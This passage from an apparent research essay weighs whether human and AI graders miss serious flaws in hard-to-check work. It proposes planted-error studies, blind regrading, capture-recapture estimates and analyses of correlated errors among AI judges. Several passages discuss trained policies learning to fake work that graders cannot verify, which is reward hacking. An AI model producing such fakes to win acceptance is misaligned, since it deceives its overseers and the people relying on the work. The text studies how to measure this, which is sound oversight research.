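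Both collections also favor work that graders can assess, since each job produces something a person can inspect and compare with a professional's version. The *Remote Labor Index* leaves out projects that depend on dealing with a client or working in a team. A 30-year policy or a choice between research programs would not fit either format. The link between stakes and grader reliability is therefore unmeasured, and these benchmarks leave out much of the work where that link would matter most.

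### When high stakes bring better checking

The optimists' claim that people check important work more carefully depends partly on how much time experts have. Kallel and El Louadi point out that AI makes new claims easier to produce, while experts' hours still limit how many they can audit. However, experts can choose what to read.

Suppose an AI produces 200 claims a month in some field. A flaw in any of 20 important claims would do 100 units of harm, and a flaw in any of the other 180 would do 1. Experts have 500 hours a month, and each audit takes 25 hours, so they can check 20 claims. If they check the important ones, the unchecked claims make up 90% of the total but only about 8% of the potential harm.

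Now suppose an important claim takes 125 hours to audit. The experts have time to check only four, which leaves 82% of the stakes in unchecked claims. They are still right to check the important claims first, because an hour spent on those covers 20 times as much potential harm as an hour spent on a minor claim. More money would help if it could bring in more qualified people, but that may take years in a small specialty.

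The experts also have to recognize which claims are important before they check them. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had known for more than a century that it mattered and had agreed on what it meant. They could prepare the statement in advance and devote computing time to the proof as soon as it arrived. Experts have no such advance notice that a routine-looking memo is important, or that fifty later papers will use a small lemma.

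A browser maker has good reason to pay for proofs of its cryptographic code, because a breach would drive away its users. A company that assesses its own AI system bears the cost of any delay, while much of the harm from a wrong assessment would fall on other people. Regulators can change these incentives by making the company liable or requiring an outside review. But they still cannot get a decisive test if nobody knows how to build one, and an outside reviewer who shares the company's mistaken theory will approve the same system.

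## What evidence could tell the two views apart

People discover a grader's mistake only when they recheck the work with a better method. They do this most often for work that is easy to check, so known mistakes come disproportionately from such work.

Suppose a company accepts 10,000 pieces of AI work. On the optimistic view, five of them have serious flaws, and later checks expose four of the five. On the pessimistic view, 80 have serious flaws, mostly in work that is hard to check, and later checks expose only 5% of them, which is also four. The company knows of four seriously flawed pieces in both cases, so a low count of known serious flaws is no reason to prefer either view.

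Even the flaws that people find may never be made public. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that mathematicians are used to mistakes in published papers, including theorems that are false as stated, but rarely correct them in public. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers, and it flagged a mistake in five. All five mistakes were real, including one in a section of Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper with a calculation that Castillo-Ramirez had wondered about for some time. These results suggest that the AI's warnings were reliable, but they don't show how many mistakes it missed. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, medicine and psychology have large literatures on their own error rates, while mathematicians have little beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong.

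### Where the predictions differ

| Measurement | If missed flaws are mostly minor | If missed flaws gather in hard, important work |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate by severity, at equal checking difficulty | Falls steeply as flaws get worse | Falls little in work that is hard to check |
| Miss rate by checking difficulty, at equal severity | Rises modestly, and extra time brings it down | Rises sharply, even with extra time |
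| Miss rate by stakes | Falls, because people check more | Stays level or rises, because important work is harder to check |
| Longer training with the same grader | Missed flaws stay rare or become milder | Missed flaws shift towards tasks the policy can't do honestly |
| Delayed rechecking | Serious flaws surface early, and later finds are mostly minor | Serious flaws keep turning up for years |

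No single study could fill in the whole table. Experiments can control how severe a flaw is and how hard the work is to check, but the flaws are artificial. Real outcomes show the actual harm, though often only much later, and it is hard to trace to a cause.

### Planting errors

When researchers plant errors themselves, they know how many there are to find. A full experiment needs at least four groups of flawed outputs, covering minor and serious flaws in work that is easy to check and in work that is hard to check. Graders should see these mixed with sound outputs, because otherwise a grader could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

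The groups have to be large. To tell two miss rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

flawed outputs. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For miss rates of 5% and 10%, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. Four such groups would take about 1,700 flawed outputs.

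A smaller test could support the optimists' claim about serious flaws. In the earlier example, a grader that missed 20% of minor flaws could miss at most about 1.8% of serious ones. If it caught all 165 serious flaws in a test, researchers could be 95% confident that its miss rate for serious flaws was below that limit.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the crossed design. They took 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and had AI models insert 357 errors. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. Twelve AI reviewing systems read the altered papers and clean copies. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and the three strongest caught 57–73% of the subtle ones.

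The result supports the optimists less than it seems to, because the three levels mix how wrong a statement is with how easily a reader can see the error. Percentages that add up to more than 100% count as blatant, and a flipped sign in a minor term counts as subtle. Some of the rise in detection therefore comes from how the levels are defined. The dispute is mainly about fatal flaws that are hard to see. To study those, researchers would have to rate how much damage a flaw would do separately from how much work it takes to confirm.

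The same experiment is more informative about the difficulty of checking. A reader can check a sum from the page, but checking a citation may mean opening another paper. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and only 18% of the citation errors. On machine learning papers the figures were 91% and 58%, perhaps because the model already knew more of that literature. Anthropic's agent Claude Code could have downloaded the papers cited in the astrophysics set but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors. A system that had to read the cited papers caught 47%.

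This is what pessimists predict, although the last comparison suggests that better procedures can recover some of the loss. The system that read the cited papers also combined models from three companies, so reading may not explain all of its advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that a blatant citation error and a blatant numerical error may not be equally severe. Each combination of type and level had only about 15 errors per field, so the detection rate for each combination is uncertain by up to 25 percentage points either way.

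*EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, separates two kinds of flaw more cleanly. Its researchers changed one digit in each of 60 correct solutions, and in another 60 they misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digit. Each AI judge saw the altered step and the original separately, and a catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. The surrounding calculations were still correct, so the harm would fall on someone who reused the rule elsewhere.

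People can plant only the flaws they think of. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) listed 62 kinds of error found in experimental psychology and planted 100 errors in ten papers. The errors were so basic that AI models had no trouble with them. Making harder ones required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its key measure. A grader's miss rate on planted errors therefore depends heavily on how ingenious the person planting them is. That rate is useful for comparing graders or kinds of flaw, but it can't show how often real work contains such flaws.

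Testing the effect of stakes would require a separate experiment. Researchers could give two groups of graders the same hospital memo, tell one group that it is a training exercise and the other that a ministry will act on it, and record how long each group spends and which errors it catches. If the second group worked longer but still accepted the wrong travel time, scrutiny would protect less than optimists suppose.

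### Regrading a random sample

To learn about natural flaws, researchers can draw a random sample of outputs at each level of checking difficulty and have experts regrade them without seeing the original verdicts. The sample must include both accepted and rejected outputs so that researchers can calculate the grader's miss rate.

Existing audits cover only parts of this design. The large reviews of programming tests examined only tasks that looked suspicious, and METR's maintainers reviewed mostly short patches to code they knew well.

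The main reason is the amount of expert time required. If one output in ten is flawed, finding 430 flaws means regrading about 4,300 outputs. At three hours each, that is more than six years of one expert's working time for a single group. Detecting a large difference, such as a 10% miss rate versus a 40% one, takes only about 29 flaws per group, or about 290 outputs.

Experts overlook flaws too, but two of them working separately can estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 serious flaws and another finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The first reviewer found ten of the second reviewer's 15, or two thirds. If the first reviewer found two thirds of all the flaws, the total is

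20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different flaws, so an estimated five remain unseen.

Biologists use the same method to count animals, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged animals turn up in the next. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to a count of migrating fish in 1896. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that others have used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs. The simple formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be caught. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a version for two inspectors, which needs only the number of defects each found alone and the number both found.

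Some flaws are harder to catch than others, however. Suppose there are 60 serious flaws, and 30 of them are invisible to both reviewers. The reviewers could still find 20 and 15 of the visible ones, with ten in common, and would still estimate a total of 30. Together they would have missed 35 flaws rather than the estimated five, and the first reviewer's miss rate would be 67% rather than the estimated 33%.

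The formula can also give too high a total if one reviewer concentrates on the statistics and the other on the medical reasoning, because they will have few findings in common. But in the work that pessimists worry about, reviewers are more likely to share a mistaken theory, which makes the estimate too low. Webster and Kemp also found that some widely used forms of the estimate are often too low.

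Researchers can test for this by planting flaws in the sample. If two reviewers appear to have missed only 17% of the natural flaws between them but both overlook half of the planted ones, the 17% estimate is probably too low.

### Nine judges and two votes

AI judges would make regrading much cheaper, and a company could ask several of them instead of one. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

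Kohli recorded when each judge was wrong and measured how strongly the errors of each two judges went together. The average correlation was 0.391, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that the judges always erred on the same pairs. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, a standard formula gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. A thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

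All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% that independence would predict. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

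Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 votes. On a separate test with fixed correct answers, Kohli found they were worth two.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate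 models have more strongly correlated errors, but it found that models from the same developer resembled each other more.

Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but did not always make it more accurate. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

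Using another kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This may be partly because the human raters followed conventions nobody had told the judges about.

The psychology experiment offers some evidence on the other side, because different models were surprisingly uncorrelated in which planted errors they caught. A reviewer searching a long paper can notice many different things, whereas judges choosing between fixed answers all face the same question. Pooling models may therefore work better for finding flaws than for deciding whether a piece of work is sound. Even then, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* points out that the pooled models might all miss whole categories of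 error.

The correlation figure can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues changed some of the reference answers so that judges that favour answers because of their position on the page would be wrong together. The panel's apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable. They recommend checking a panel against about 100 examples with trusted answers. Developers can find such examples for arithmetic, but there may be none for judgements about research strategy.

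### Waiting for outcomes

Real outcomes are the only direct evidence of how much harm accepted flaws do. A company could store every verdict its graders give, follow a random sample of the accepted work for several years, and record each flaw that appears and the harm it caused.

Suppose the company finds 20 serious flaws in 1,000 accepted outputs in the first year, eight in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. That would suggest few are left. If it found five every year, there would be no sign that the flaws were running out. But the count can also fall because people stop looking, so the company would have to search equally hard each year.

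Decisions whose results take decades need an earlier test. When a ministry accepts the hospital memo, it could ask the author to predict how long ambulances will take after the closure, then compare the prediction with the records six months later. A bad prediction would expose the flaw before the ministry used the same reasoning elsewhere, though an accurate one would not prove that the closure was wise.

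Nobody seems to have followed a random sample of AI work in this way and compared the outcomes by severity and by how hard the work was to check. The method would still miss harms that leave no visible trace.

### Training with the faults in chosen places

Researchers can test whether the location of a grader's errors changes what a policy learns by training copies of one model with graders that differ only in where they err. Zhang's paired runs compared weak tests with thorough ones, but the weak tests had gaps wherever their writers happened to leave them. A more direct experiment would train one copy with a grader that errs only on easy tasks, another with a grader that errs only on hard tasks, and a third with an accurate grader.

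The comparison is fair only if both faulty graders reward about the same number of wrong answers at the start. Suppose the policy fails 10% of easy tasks and 95% of hard ones. In 1,000 attempts at each, a grader that misses 19% of wrong answers on easy tasks would accept 19 of them, and so would a grader that misses 2% on hard tasks. If the copy trained with errors on hard tasks later produced many more accepted fakes than the other copy, the cause would be where the errors fell rather than how many there were. Researchers should test both random faults and faults that a repeatable trick can trigger, because policies respond to them very differently.

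Such a study would also have to go beyond the usual models and tasks. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies trained agents on long projects. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because an audit before training may miss errors that only a better policy would trigger.

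Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what happens when errors fall on hard tasks. To find out whether real graders' errors fall on those tasks, researchers would need to use planted errors and regrading.

### Grading first and proving later

Mathematics allows a nearly complete recheck of graders' verdicts. Researchers could pick new papers at random and have human referees and AI judges record their verdicts. The referees would also say how sure they were and which steps worried them. The researchers would then turn each proof into a form that a computer can check, to find out which flaws each referee or judge had missed and whether those flaws affected the result.

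Axiom Math's recheck of the classification of finite simple groups provides part of the evidence needed to tell the two views apart. Besides many minor errors, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The company has promised to publish its list of corrections. Mathematicians could then rate each correction for severity and for how hard the passage was to check, but they can't recover what the original referees thought of the passage.

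The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes it as a key theorem in the classification and reports that its proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. An optimist could call the flaw harmless because nothing that relied on the theorem was false, while a pessimist could call it fatal because readers had accepted an invalid proof of a key step. A grader that rewards valid proofs would have made a serious mistake by accepting this one. Researchers therefore need to decide before the recheck whether to judge an error's severity by its effect on the argument or on the conclusion.

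Researchers also need to count the papers that nobody manages to formalize. If the OpenAI manuscripts that came with Lean code were the easiest to formalize, their error rate is weak evidence about the rest. Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that even for those papers, nobody has yet systematically run the tests needed to interpret the code. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system in which an AI judge compares each formal statement with the original problem, so the check still depends on a grader that can err.

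A good result here would show that experts rarely miss fatal flaws in work that is extremely difficult but precisely stated. It would be much weaker evidence about how often they miss such flaws in work that nobody can state precisely enough for a computer to check.

### Results that should change minds

Optimists should reconsider if skilled graders with plenty of time miss serious flaws planted in hard-to-check work about as often as they miss minor ones. The old experiments on medical reviewers already suggest this, but those reviewers were short of time. Optimists should also reconsider if, in paired training, a current model trained with grading errors on hard tasks learns to fake that work and carries the habit over to tasks with accurate graders.

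Pessimists should reconsider if the miss rate for serious flaws in hard-to-check work is less than a tenth of the rate for minor ones, and if regrading a random sample of real work gives the same result. The regraders would have to catch most of the flaws planted in their sample. Otherwise, their failure to find serious natural flaws would be weak evidence that there are none. The case would be stronger if serious flaws kept getting rarer over a few years of steady searching.

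The most likely result may lie between these. Suppose graders miss serious flaws a third as often as minor ones, and nine in ten flaws are minor. If a serious flaw does ten times as much harm as a minor one, missed serious flaws cause about 27% of the loss from all missed flaws. If it does a hundred times as much, they cause about 79%. The same miss rates would support either view, depending on how much more harm serious flaws do, and most of these designs do not measure that.
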